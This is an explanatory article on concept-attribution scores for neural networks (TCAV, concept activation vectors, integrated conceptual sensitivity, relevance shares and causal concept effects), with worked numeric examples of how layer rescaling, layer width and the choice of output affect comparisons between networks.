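# Comparing how strongly neural networks depend on a named concept

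## What a concept score measures

Concept attribution is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A concept score measures how much an output depends on a concept, meaning a property that a person can name and label in examples, such as "striped" in a photograph or "female speaker" in a recording. The older saliency maps mark the pixels that weigh most in a single decision, but they don't show whether the pattern, colour or outline of the marked region made the difference. A concept score can measure how much the output "zebra" depends on stripes, and a single score can cover a whole class of images.

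*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method on which much of the field builds. It requires no retraining, and the concept need not be among the labels the network learned. In one example, a network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. The score of a certain kind of aneurysm was fairly high for grade 1, although doctors take that sign as evidence of a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor the researchers consulted wanted to tell the model to give the sign less weight.

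### From an image to a concept vector

A network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An analyst can split the network at any layer into a lower function f, which turns the input x into the list of numbers at that layer, and an upper function h, which turns that list into the output. The list f(x) is the *activation* of the input at that layer, and it can be long. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) gives 100,352 numbers for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a common image classifier, and more than a million for a recent classifier. The output of h is a set of *logits*, the raw scores of the classes before the network turns them into probabilities. Below, h(f(x)) stands for the logit of one class, zebra.

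The *gradient* of h at f(x) is a list of numbers, one for each entry of the activation. Each number is the rate at which the zebra logit changes when that entry increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Anyone with the network's weights can compute the gradient in one backward pass, the same operation used in training.

No entry of the activation is labeled "stripes", so the analyst has to locate the concept by example. The *probe set* consists of inputs with the concept and inputs without it. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 concept images from a search engine, with random photographs as the other group. The inputs without the concept deserve more care than they usually get. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that the choice of these inputs is rather arbitrary and can strongly affect the result.

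From the activations of the two groups the analyst derives a *concept vector* (CAV), a direction in the layer's space that points from examples without the concept towards examples with it. There are two usual ways to do so. The original one trains a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. The boundary of such a classifier is flat, a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more, and the concept vector is its normal, the direction at right angles to it. The other way is simpler and needs no training: average the activations of each group and subtract,

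v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

FastCAV, a method by Schmalwasser and colleagues, starts the vector at the mean of all examples instead of the mean of the examples without the concept. This changes the vector's length but not its direction.

Schmalwasser and colleagues state that the classifier's normal and the difference of means agree when the activations of both groups follow bell-shaped distributions that spread equally far in every direction. Real activations rarely meet this condition. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) simulated two-dimensional activations in which the concept shifted points along one axis while unrelated noise stretched both groups along a slanted line. The difference of means stayed on the concept's axis, but the classifier's normal turned away from it because a classifier separates the groups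 best when its direction cancels the noise. They also tested image networks with artificially inserted concepts, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. The difference of means lay closer to the true direction in every convolutional layer of the network they examined, though the classifier separated the examples better.

Pahde and colleagues conclude that the difference of means is suited to measuring sensitivity, and that a classifier may be preferable for detecting whether a given input has the concept. That seems right, but a difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the groups. If most of the striped photographs show animals and most of the others show furniture, the vector will point partly towards animals, whichever formula is used to compute it.

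### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

The *sensitivity* of a class to a concept, at one input, is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation moves along the concept vector. For a smooth h this equals the inner product of the gradient with the vector,

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

that is, the sum of the products of matching entries. Kim and colleagues scale v to length one. The *TCAV score* is then the share of a class's inputs for which S(x) is positive.

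As an invented example, suppose the layer has two units, so each activation is a point (a, b), and the probe set has four photographs. The two striped photographs have activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), whose mean is (4, 5). The two plain ones have activations (0, 1) and (2, 1), whose mean is (1, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the concept vector (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the rest of the network computes the zebra logit as ab − b². The gradient of the logit with respect to the activation is then (b, a − 2b).

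The table gives the sensitivities of five photographs of zebras. The first photograph has the activation (5, 2), where the logit is 6 and the gradient is (2, 1), so its sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Sensitivity is the rate at which the logit changes along the concept vector. A step of 0.1 in that direction changes the activation to (5.06, 2.08) and raises the logit by about 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2, to about 6.2. The table also gives sensitivities for the other kind of concept vector, which is the normal of a maximum-margin classifier, the kind of classifier most often used for this purpose. For these four probe photographs, the normal is (1, 4), or about (0.24, 0.97) when scaled to length one.

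| Zebra photograph | Activation | Gradient | Sensitivity, difference of means | Sensitivity, classifier normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.46 |
| B | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 2.18 |
| C | (3, 2) | (2, −1) | 0.4 | −0.49 |
| D | (5, 3) | (3, −1) | 1.0 | −0.24 |
| E | (2, 3) | (3, −4) | −1.4 | −3.15 |
| **TCAV score** | | | **0.8** | **0.4** |

Both columns use the same network, probe set and zebras, yet stripes appear to favour the class under one score and mostly count against it under the other. Four probe photographs are far too few to make either vector reliable, but a larger probe set does not remove the disagreement, which has the same source as in the simulation by Pahde and colleagues.

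Practitioners read a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0 as a mostly negative one, and near 0.5 as no influence. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports scores consistent with this reading for the concept "dog" across all 1,000 classes of a ResNet50. They are clearly positive for the dog breeds and mostly close to 0.5 for the other classes. The reading is still a convention, because a concept that strongly raises the logit for half of a class's inputs and strongly lowers it for the other half also scores 0.5.

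The score also doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivities. If the sensitivity of photograph B were 220 instead of 2.2, the score would still be 0.8. The tutorial for Captum, a software library that implements TCAV, gives a real example. It tests the striped concept on 50 zebra photographs in three layers of the classifier GoogLeNet, using 120 striped images against 120 random ones. It replaces the single gradient with integrated gradients (an average of gradients along a path). The share of positive sensitivities is 1.0 or 0.98 in every layer, for each of two random sets. In one layer, the share is the same for both random sets, but the magnitude that the software also prints is 2.20 with the first set and 1.08 with the second.

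### Present, readable, used

Three claims about a concept such as stripes are easy to confuse. The first is that a photograph contains stripes, which doesn't depend on the network that processes it. The second is that a simple classifier can read stripes from a layer's activations; the classifier's accuracy is the concept's *recoverability* at that layer. The third is that the zebra logit depends on stripes. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) measures the last two separately. The classifier's accuracy shows whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivity is meant to show whether the network uses it.

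*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that a classifier can read an object's colour without error from the final convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, before the network is trained. Shape and texture were also readable well above chance. High recoverability can therefore come from the images and the network's architecture alone, before the network has learned any decision that the concept could influence.

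Training also doesn't remove information that a task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. A classifier then read the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the starting vectors were random, accuracy in the networks trained on ordinary data fell to between 60 and 63%, still above chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the general case as "leftover" information, which earlier processing steps leave behind and later ones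 never access.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, and Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both in one network. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, to count squares and rectangles. To test whether the network used the information in a patch, they copied the patch's activation from one image into the network's run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a classifier could read the total from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying the patch had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the total was only weakly readable from the same patches, yet copying one could change the answer from 1 to 2. In the early layers, the total was hardly readable. This is one small network tested on synthetic images, and copying a patch transfers everything encoded in it, not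 only the count. Still, the results show that neither high nor low recoverability settles whether the output depends on the concept.

Language models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and split those activations into thousands of features. They ranked the features by their weight in the classifier, and again by the gradient of the model's preference for answering "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only in the classifier and 1% for random features. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) had earlier used removal to test whether language models use a property,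 erasing it from the activations and measuring the effect on the main task.

So a concept score has to measure how the output responds to the concept, and sensitivity does. But an error in the concept vector can make the measured sensitivity wrong. Pahde and colleagues built a two-unit model with weights (1, −1) and a concept that moves activations along (1, 1). The inner product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the concept has no effect on the output. The measured sensitivity was 0 when they used the difference of means as the concept vector. When they used the classifier's normal instead, the sensitivity varied with the angle of the unrelated noise, and an analyst would have reported a dependence that does not exist. High classifier accuracy doesn't rule out this error, because tilting the normal away from the concept direction is part of what makes the classifier accurate.

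### What people compare

Concept scores are usually compared with one another. Someone choosing between two networks, for example, wants to know which depends more on a suspect concept. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) is typical of current practice. It reports TCAV scores for three architectures that predict whether a species is present at a place, then ranks the concepts within one of the three. Scores are also compared between layers to locate where a concept begins to matter. These comparisons can mislead. *GCAV* (2025) found that GoogLeNet's scores for the class zebra fluctuated from layer to layer, and that in one layer they were high for every concept tried.

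Two networks with the same architecture that differ only in their random starting weights should have similar sensitivity profiles (lists of scores over a fixed set of concepts) if the profile describes what networks learn from the task. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) computed such profiles for skin-cancer classifiers in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. The rank correlation between TCAV profiles averaged 0.32 for networks with the same architecture but different random seeds, and 0.07 for different classifiers. A second method, which altered the concepts in generated images and recorded the change in the logit, gave 0.88 and 0.72 on the same networks. Much of the disagreement between the TCAV profiles therefore seems to come from the score rather than the classifiers.

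Comparing networks is also difficult because they do not share a coordinate system. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and shuffling them leaves every output unchanged if the next layer's incoming weights are shuffled to match. A layer of only ten units allows 3,628,800 orders, and *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the numbers for successive layers multiply. Separate training runs settle on different arrangements even where they learn much the same thing. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) compared the vectors that two systems assign to the same 20,000 English words. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01. It was 0.86 when each word was instead described by its similarity to 300 fixed anchor words. An analyst therefore has to find the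 concept vector separately in each network, since a vector copied from another network would point in an arbitrary direction.

Even then, two networks with equal scores may not depend equally on the concept. Karasan (2026) states in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that a statistic meant to describe what a network computes should keep its value under any change of hidden coordinates that leaves the computation intact. Reordering a layer's units doesn't change sensitivity, because the gradient and the concept vector are reordered in the same way, but rescaling the layer does. Sensitivity is measured in logits per unit of distance, and each network has its own unit. Suppose two networks each have a sensitivity of 2, but plain and striped images lie 5 units apart in the first and half a unit apart in the second. Moving from plain to striped at that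 rate adds 10 to the logit in the first network and 1 in the second.

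## Choosing a score that can be compared

The two networks have equal sensitivities but differ in the distance between plain and striped images. Scaling the concept vector to length one discards that difference. Other scores combine the gradient and the probe set differently, but each leaves something out. Rescaling a network's internal activations also changes some of these scores, even when the network's outputs stay the same.

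Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that attribution methods all compare the output at an activation with the output at modified activations. The methods differ mainly in how they modify the activation and how they summarise the comparison. The scores below all modify the activation inside the network, unlike the causal concept effect, which requires changing the input.

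Below, g is the gradient of the class logit at one input. The *concept gap* d is the unscaled difference of means, |d| is its length, and u = d/|d| is the unit-length concept vector.

### Scores from a single gradient

The TCAV score is called the *sign count* below because it only counts how often g · u is positive. It runs from 0 to 1 and has no unit, but it saturates easily. It always saturates in the layer just before the logits, because the logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Every input therefore has the same gradient, so g · u has the same sign for all of them and the score is 0 or 1 for practically any direction, meaningful or not. An average near 0.5 over many concept vectors may then consist entirely of zeros and ones.

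Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, found this pattern in practice. Sign counts for irrelevant concepts typically came out at 0 or 1, and flipped between the two when the researchers resampled the probe set. In one test, a small network told vertical from horizontal bars without error on new images. The bars were red or green, and colour had no relation to orientation, yet colour received a significant sign count in two of the three layers. (Smoothed TCAV scores, which replace the jump at zero with a gradual rise, are a remedy for sampling noise.)

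The *mean sensitivity* is the average of g · u over the inputs. It can take any value and is measured in logits per unit of activation distance. It keeps the size of the effect, but positive and negative sensitivities cancel. Fel and colleagues instead average the square of the attribution, which prevents the cancelling but loses the sign.

Using the unscaled gap gives the *gap effect*, the average of g · d, measured in logits. It estimates how much the logit would change if the activation moved the whole distance between the two groups of the probe set, assuming the gradient stays constant along the way.

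The *cosine* between the gradient and the concept vector is g · u / |g|. It ranges from −1 to 1 and has no units. Dividing by |g| removes the effect of the output's steepness from the score, so a network whose logit barely responds to anything can have the same cosine as one whose logit responds strongly.

The five invented zebra photographs from the previous section, with the gap (3, 4), give the following values. The last column is the exact change in the logit ab − b² when the activation moves by the whole gap.

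| Zebra photograph | Sensitivity g · u | Cosine | Gap effect g · d | Exact change over the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.89 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 2.2 | 0.98 | 11 | 7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.18 | 2 | −2 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.32 | 5 | 1 |
| E | −1.4 | −0.28 | −7 | −11 |
| **Mean** | 0.84 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

*Concept-based Interpretability*, a documentation page for the Captum software, defines another variant, a "magnitude" score equal to the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of all absolute sensitivities. For the five zebras this is 5.6/7.0 = 0.8. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and the length of the concept vector cancels out. Captum's source code, however, computes a plain average of gradient times classifier weights, without scaling the weights to length one. This explains how the tutorial's magnitudes of 2.20 and 1.08 could exceed 1. Those numbers also depend on whatever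 length the weight vector had after the classifier was trained, so they are unsuitable even for comparing two random sets in one layer.

### Finite steps and paths

The exact changes in the table are all 4 logits lower than the gap effects, because a gradient describes the output only near the current activation and the logit curves downwards along the gap. For photograph C, the sign also differs, because a small step towards stripes raises the logit but the full step lowers it.

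In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) therefore replace the gradient with a finite step. Their score is the class probability at f(x) + αu minus the class probability at f(x), with α = 10 in all their experiments. To test it, they raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue in a set of lymph-node images, so that a network could learn to use contrast as a cue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded the change in the prediction. The finite-step score had a rank correlation of 0.85 with this change, while the gradient had a correlation of −0.09, indistinguishable from chance. The advantage was smaller on clothing images with altered textures, where the finite step put 64% of image pairs in the right order and the gradient 53%.

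A step of fixed length is hard to defend when comparing networks, though. The earlier pair of networks had gaps of 5 units and half a unit, so a step of 10 units is twice the gap in the first network and twenty times the gap in the second. A step of d covers the same fraction of the gap in both, and gives the score in the last column of the table. Even this step can lead to activations that no image produces. Zebras already have stripes, so adding d exaggerates them, and subtracting d takes photograph A to (2, −2), which is impossible in a layer that outputs no negative numbers.

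Schrouff and colleagues follow a path instead. Their *Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity* (ICS) starts from a baseline activation a′, such as that of a black image, and multiplies two factors:

ICS(x) = [(f(x) − a′) · u] × [average of ∇h · u on the straight line from a′ to f(x)].

The ICS multiplies the distance from the baseline to the input along the concept vector by the average sensitivity on the path between them. If the baseline for photograph A is the mean plain photograph, (1, 1), the distance along u is 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2. The average gradient on the path is (1.5, 0), so the average sensitivity is 0.9. The ICS is 3.2 × 0.9 = 2.88, out of a total difference of 6 logits between the photograph and the baseline. Schrouff and colleagues use probabilities rather than logits, and average the ICS over the inputs of a class.

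On the bar images, ICS was close to 0 for colour and about 50% or −50% for orientation. In a network that recognises basketball photographs, the ball, jersey, floor and hoop all had a sign count of 1, but ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second. The sign counts for the players' perceived gender and race were also high, though no more than 0.91, while their ICS values were indistinguishable from those of concept vectors trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues add that this does not prove the network is unbiased.

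ICS does not preserve the direction of the concept's influence. Reversing the concept vector changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product unchanged, so a positive ICS means that the input's position along the concept axis raised the output relative to the baseline. The second factor alone shows whether more of the concept raises the output, and an analyst who needs to know this should report that factor separately. ICS also depends on the baseline and has no guaranteed bounds, although Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw values above 1.

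If the baseline a′ is f(x) − λu, a step backward from f(x) along the concept vector, the ICS simplifies to the output at f(x) minus the output at a′. It is then a finite-step score that removes the concept instead of adding it.

### Relevance shares

Relevance methods divide the output among neurons instead of differentiating it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as relevance and passes it back through the layers. If neuron i contributes z_ij to neuron j's total input z_j, it receives the fraction z_ij/z_j of neuron j's relevance. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) treats each channel of a layer as one concept and adds up the channel's relevance over all positions in the image.

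A channel rarely corresponds to a concept an analyst named in advance. Scoring named concepts requires writing the activation as a weighted sum of concept vectors, as *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) describes. A concept's relevance can then be defined as its weight in the sum times the sensitivity to its vector. Dividing each relevance's absolute value by the total of the absolute values gives shares between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Without the absolute values, relevances of 5 and −4 would give "shares" of 5 and −4.

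The shares lose the overall strength of the dependence and its direction. They also depend on the whole list of concepts. Suppose the activation is (4, 2) and the logit is the sum of the two entries, 6. With the vectors (1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1) for grass, the activation is 4 parts stripes and 2 parts grass, and stripes have a share of 4/6. Now replace grass with "animal", whose vector is (1, 1). The activation becomes 2 parts stripes and 2 parts animal, the relevances are 2 and 4, and the share of stripes falls to 2/6. Neither the network nor the photograph has changed. (Variance shares, which divide up the variation of an output rather than its value, are another way to compare concepts within one network.)

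The choice of relevance method also matters, and the best method varies with the architecture. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers set the most relevant channels to zero and measured how far the output changed. One variant of LRP identified the most influential channels in the segmentation network UNet, the plain gradient did in DeepLabV3+, and a second LRP variant did in two object detectors. In the 2023 experiments, that second variant and a simpler method, activation times gradient, were almost equally good at detecting outliers in VGG16 (70.9 and 70.4 out of 100) and ResNet18 (78.8 and 78.3), but the LRP variant was better in EfficientNet-B0 (82.8 and 72.9). VGG16 and ResNet18 use ReLU, for which the two calculations nearly coincide, while EfficientNet uses a smoother function. The same relevance formula can therefore measure different things in different architectures.

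### Rescaling a layer without changing the network

ReLU, the function between the layers of many networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying its input by a positive number s therefore multiplies its output by s. If the weights and biases that feed a ReLU layer are multiplied by s and the next layer's incoming weights are divided by s, the network's output stays the same for every input. By Karasan's criterion, a score should not change either.

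With s = 10, photograph A's activation becomes (50, 20) and its gradient becomes (0.2, 0.1). The vector u keeps its direction and length, so the sensitivity falls by the factor s, from 2.0 to 0.2. The sign count and the cosine do not change. The gap effect also stays at 10, because the gap grows to (30, 40) and 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 10. ICS with an image as its baseline is unchanged too, since the distance from the baseline grows as the sensitivity shrinks. A step of fixed length α covers a tenth of its former share of the gap.

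The factor can also differ from neuron to neuron, and then fewer scores stay the same. For example, a gradient of (1, −1) and a concept vector of (2, 1) have a dot product of 1. If we multiply the first neuron's activation by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4, the gradient becomes (0.25, −1). If the concept vector is an unscaled difference of means, it becomes (8, 1), because each entry grows by the same factor as its neuron's activation, as Pahde and colleagues show in general. The dot product is still 2 − 1 = 1.

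The weights of some classifiers shrink instead when an activation is scaled up. If the first activation is four times as large, a quarter of the weight gives the same classification, so the normal changes from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1). Its dot product with the gradient is 0.125 − 1 = −0.875. The concept now appears to lower the logit rather than raise it, even though the network computes the same function. The table compares the scores on this example, with both kinds of vector starting at (2, 1).

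| Score | Original | Both neurons × 4 | First neuron × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap effect, difference of means | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity, difference of means at length one | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Cosine, difference of means | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Product with unscaled classifier normal | 1 | 0.06 | −0.875 |
| Sensitivity, classifier normal at length one | 0.45 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Cosine, classifier normal | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.76 |

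The units explain the pattern. Each entry of the gradient is in logits per unit of one neuron's activation, and each entry of the gap is in units of that activation, so the neuron's unit cancels when the two are multiplied. A classifier's weight is also per unit of activation. Multiplying it by the gradient leaves the unit squared in the denominator, so changing the unit affects some neurons' contributions more than others.

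Unequal rescaling also affects ICS with an image baseline. If the first neuron in the zebra example is multiplied by 4, the ICS of photograph A rises from 2.88 to 5.51, out of the same 6 logits. This happens because the first factor in the ICS measures distance along u as if all neurons had the same units. When the path runs along the gap and covers a fixed part of it, the ICS is a difference between two outputs, so rescaling doesn't change it.

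Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its relevance when relevance is computed as activation times gradient, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows. Relevances for named concepts are also unchanged if the concept gaps add up exactly to the activation. If the gaps only approximate the activation by least squares, the fit depends on the neurons' units, and so does each concept's share of the relevance.

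Exact rescaling requires an activation function, such as ReLU, whose output scales by the same positive factor as its input. EfficientNet's smoother function lacks this property. Invariance to rescaling still matters for EfficientNet, because separately trained networks have no common unit of activation.

### Which classifiers reverse the scaling

Linear discriminant analysis behaves as in the example. Its normal is Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the groups, a table of how the neurons vary together. If a neuron's activation grows by a factor of 4, its entry in d grows by 4, its variance grows by 16, and its entry in the normal shrinks by 4. Because ΣΣ⁻¹d = d, an analyst who has only the normal and the covariance can recover the difference of means by multiplying them. Fel and colleagues note that the normal of a least-squares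 classifier has the same direction. Both classifiers need a Σ that has an inverse, which requires more examples than neurons.

Pahde and colleagues prove the same inverse scaling for logistic regression without a penalty on the size of its weights. They also show the effect in a simulation, where stretching the concept's axis by a factor of 1,000 turned the classifier's normal away from that axis but left the difference of means on it. The proof requires a best set of weights to exist. None exists if a flat boundary can separate the two groups completely, because larger weights then always fit better. In a layer with 100,352 numbers, a probe set of a few hundred images is practically always separable.

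Most concept vectors come from penalised classifiers, such as support vector machines, ridge and lasso regression, which do not consistently follow either rule. The penalty depends on the size of the weights, which depends on the neurons' units, so changing the units changes the balance between fit and penalty. In the zebra example, the maximum-margin normal was (1, 4), the difference between the closest two photographs of opposite groups. Multiplying the first neuron's activations by 4 makes it (4, 4), so here the normal scales with the data, as a difference of means does. It usually would not if more photographs lay on the margin. The analyst therefore cannot tell in advance whether a change of units will raise or lower the score.

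In Pahde and colleagues' experiment with generated bird images, the method used to compute the concept direction changed how three architectures compared. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as the wing, and all other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. The score was the distance between the sign count and 0.5, which has a maximum of 0.5. VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 all reached the maximum with the difference of means, but only ResNet18 reached it with classifier normals. Someone relying on the classifier normals would have concluded that ResNet18 depends more on the defining parts, although the task forced all three networks to use them.

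ResNet18's perfect result may not be evidence that the vectors were good. After its last block, that network only averages over positions and takes weighted sums, so a sign count at the block's output is 0 or 1 for practically any direction. Pahde and colleagues also found the concepts poorly localised in ResNet18.

An analyst who prefers a penalised classifier can first standardise the layer by dividing each neuron's activation by its standard deviation over a fixed set of images. The analyst then trains the classifier on the standardised activations and multiplies each entry of the gradient by the same neuron's standard deviation. Any rescaling factor then cancels, whichever classifier is used. Dividing the classifier's weights by the standard deviations instead, which is the usual way to express a decision boundary in the original units, would bring the sign flips back. Pahde and colleagues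 found that rescaling the activations brought classifier normals closer to the true concept direction in VGG16, but the difference of means was still closer with every kind of preprocessing they tried.

Standardising deals with one neuron at a time, but a network with two linear steps and no ReLU between them can also mix neurons in the first step and unmix them in the second without affecting its outputs. This leaves the gap effect unchanged, because the changes to the gap and the gradient cancel out, but it generally changes cosines and sensitivities to a vector of length one.

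### The width of the layer

Cosines are also hard to compare between layers of different widths (the number of values in an activation), because a random direction tends to have a smaller cosine with the gradient in a wider layer. Suppose the gradient is fixed in a layer of width m, and a direction of length one is drawn uniformly at random. The direction's squared components along any m perpendicular axes sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/m. If one axis lies along the gradient, the squared component on that axis is the squared cosine, which therefore averages 1/m. The cosine itself averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√m.

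ResNet50's last convolutional layer has 100,352 numbers, so cosines with randomly directed vectors have a standard deviation of 0.003. Averaging each channel over its 49 positions reduces the width to 2,048 and raises the standard deviation to 0.022. A cosine of 0.02 is therefore more than six standard deviations from zero in the full layer but less than one in the averaged layer. Multiplying cosines by √m, where m is the layer's width, puts them on a common scale only if random concept vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Vectors computed from random groups of photographs are not, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Computing such vectors separately in each layer and using their cosines as the baseline is better than relying on the formula.

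Width also lowers the cosine of a genuine concept when the probe set is small. Suppose the true gap has length 5, each neuron varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe set has 50 images in each group. In a layer of 500 neurons, the error in the difference of means has a length of about 4.5, and the cosine is about 75% of its true value. In a layer of 100,000 neurons, the error has a length of about 63, and the cosine falls to 8% of its true value. The gap effect does not have this bias, because the analyst does not divide by the inflated length of the vector. The errors make the gap effect noisier, but they average out to zero.

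ICS has the same problem. For a two-class classifier, Schrouff and colleagues derive a closed form in the last layer, using a baseline at which both classes are equally likely. The ICS is then (p − 0.5) times the squared cosine between the concept vector and the output weights, where p is the predicted probability. For a random direction in a layer of m neurons, the squared cosine averages 1/m, so irrelevant concepts score near zero in a wide layer, as they should, but so do relevant concepts whose vectors are poorly estimated. In large networks with few concept images, Schrouff and colleagues obtained values below 0.1%, particularly in early layers, which tend to be wider. When they reduced the number of training examples per neuron from 30 to 0.1 on the bar images, the difference in ICS between a network that needed the concept and one that did not need it fell from 45% to 15%. Adding flipped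 and recoloured copies of the concept images recovered part of the loss in most layers of the larger networks.

### The output that the score refers to

To be comparable, scores must also be computed from the same output. Kim and colleagues define sensitivity with the logit of the class. According to the PyTorch Concepts documentation page *torch concepts.nn.functional.tcav score*, the official TCAV code instead differentiates the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the class's probability. The logit and the log probability can change in opposite directions. Suppose a network gives zebra a probability of 0.6 and horse 0.4, and a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit at a rate of 2 and the horse logit at a rate of 3. The sensitivity of the zebra logit is positive, but the logarithm of the zebra probability changes at a rate of 2 − (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = −0.4, so the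 step makes zebra less probable.

Logits are partly arbitrary, because adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the activation. In the example, a different network with identical probabilities could have rates of −1 for zebra and 0 for horse. The gap effect on a single logit therefore does not depend on the choice of internal units, but it can change with the quantity added to every logit.

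Probabilities avoid the arbitrary shift but flatten out near 0 and 1. A concept that raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 in one network may raise it only from 0.99 to 0.999 in a more confident one, although the second change is slightly larger in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the class's probability to the total probability of all other classes. They avoid both problems, and for two classes they equal the difference between the logits. They are the better default for comparing classifiers, with probabilities reported alongside when the practical consequence matters.

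The table assumes the analyst uses the same output and probe images throughout. "Standardised" means that the analyst has divided each neuron's activation by its standard deviation and adjusted the gradient to match.

| Score | Range and unit | Two concepts in one layer | One concept in two layers or networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign count, difference of means | 0 to 1, no unit | Direction of influence, not strength | Direction of influence, not strength |
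| Sign count, classifier normal | 0 to 1, no unit | Direction, if standardised | Direction, if standardised |
| Mean sensitivity, vector of length one | Any number, output per unit of activation | Strength per unit of distance, in that layer's own units | None |
| Cosine | −1 to 1, no unit | Alignment with the gradient, in that layer's own units | Only if standardised and of equal width, or relative to random concept vectors in each layer |
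| Gap effect | Any number, in units of the output | Estimated effect of each concept's own gap | Estimated effect of the gap |
| Exact change over the gap | Any number, in units of the output | Effect of each concept's own gap, including curvature | Effect of the gap, including curvature |
| ICS, image baseline | No guaranteed bounds, in units of the output | Contribution relative to the shared baseline, in that layer's own units | Only if standardised and of equal width |
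| Relevance shares | 0 to 1, sum to one | Relative weight within the chosen list | Relative weight, with the same list and a method that suits both networks; not total strength |

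## Measuring the effect of changing a concept in the input

Every score in the preceding table belongs to a layer, so to compare two networks an analyst has to choose a layer in each and allow for its units and width. The analyst can avoid this by changing the concept in the input and recording how the output changes. Reordering, rescaling or mixing neurons can't affect the resulting score if the outputs stay the same. The networks can differ in depth and design, but they must accept the same inputs and choose among the same answers. The analyst can then prepare the pairs of inputs once and run every network on them. This doesn't require access to the weights, so it also works for commercial language models that outsiders can only query.

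In the skin-cancer study by Rahman and colleagues, profiles measured this way agreed far better between networks than TCAV profiles did. But this method doesn't show where in a network the concept matters, and it requires a second version of each input that changes the concept but nothing unrelated to it.

### The causal concept effect

Let m(x) be a model's output for the input x, for example its probabilities for the possible answers. The *individual causal concept effect* of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

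ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[m(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − m(x).

U stands for the circumstances behind the input that don't depend on the concept, such as the restaurant visit that a review describes, and u is their value for x. The *do* notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal theory, means that the analyst sets the concept to c′ rather than selecting inputs that already have that value. The expectation E averages over the inputs that could result. Usually there is only one changed input, x′, and the estimate is m(x′) − m(x).

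The *causal concept effect* is the corresponding difference for inputs in general:

CaCE(c → c′) = E[m(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[m(X) | do(C = c)].

Averaging the individual effects over many pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept estimates the concept's average effect on the model's output. Goyal and colleagues proposed this measure in 2019. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on the individual effects because users mostly want to know why a model gave its output for an actual input.

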